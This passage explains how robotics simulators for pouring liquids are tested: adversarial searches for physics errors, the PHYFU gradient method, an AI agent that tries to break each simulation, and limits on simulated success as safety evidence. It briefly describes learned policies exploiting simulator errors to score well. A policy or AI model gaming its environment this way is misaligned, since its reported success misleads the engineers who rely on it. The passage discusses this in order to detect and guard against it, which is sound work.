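within the speed and force limits of the real arm. Each trial takes one coarse run and one fine run, about 17 minutes if a coarse pour takes one, so 500 trials take about six days. Averaging repeated runs would keep the search from chasing random splashes. The motions it finds show the engineers which settings to repair, and the few on which the simulators differ most are good candidates for pours with real water.

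A search can also look for violations of physical laws, which doesn't require a second simulator. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested the engines Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble this way. It changes a starting state slightly, then uses the engine's gradients to adjust that state so that the simulation reaches the original final state. If the optimization fails, the gradients are suspect. If it succeeds from a starting state that differs from the original, the forward simulation is suspect, because each final state in the tested systems should have only one starting state. *PHYFU* found 5,932 states that triggered errors, in scenes with balls, robot arms and soft bodies.

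The test by Xiao and colleagues assumes no friction and no chaotic motion, so it doesn't suit pouring water or kneading dough. Two different pours can correctly end as the same still cup of water, and kneaded dough doesn't keep its starting shape. The conservation checks in the log could be used instead, along with a search for the motions that cause the largest errors in volume or energy.

Aggarwal and Welleck assign a similar job to an AI agent, which tries to break each new simulation using only commands that the robot could give. They require that no sequence of these commands cause invalid numbers or impossible states, such as objects flying away, because reinforcement learning might otherwise learn to use them. Subtler errors can pass this test. Their example task accepts 135 to 165 ml of wine, so a 4% error in the volume would rarely change whether an attempt counts as a success.

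### When simulated success is evidence of safety

If a policy for pouring hot soup succeeds in 1,000 out of 1,000 simulated pours, its failure rate in that simulator is probably below 0.3%. That result is weak evidence of how the policy will perform in a kitchen if it was trained in the same simulator, because training selected motions that score well there, including any that score well because of the simulator's errors. Another 1,000 pours in the same simulator would be subject to the same errors.

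A second solver, like the second simulation of the cup with the porous wall, can help reveal only errors that it doesn't share with the first. In Aggarwal and Welleck's system, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 both writes and audits each simulation, so it may overlook the same errors both times. Their comparison of the simulated wine bottle's emptying rate with a real bottle's measured rate is stronger evidence, because the measurement came from outside the system.

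A simulation fitted to real liquid can still have errors. In *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation*, Schenck and Fox (2017) ran a grid search for the settings that made an SPH liquid of 2,000 to 8,000 particles best match their recordings. The tuned simulation still diverged visibly from the real water, so they used camera images to correct the particles during the pour. They point out that even an almost perfect simulator would drift, since a robot may not know how much water was in the cup at the start.
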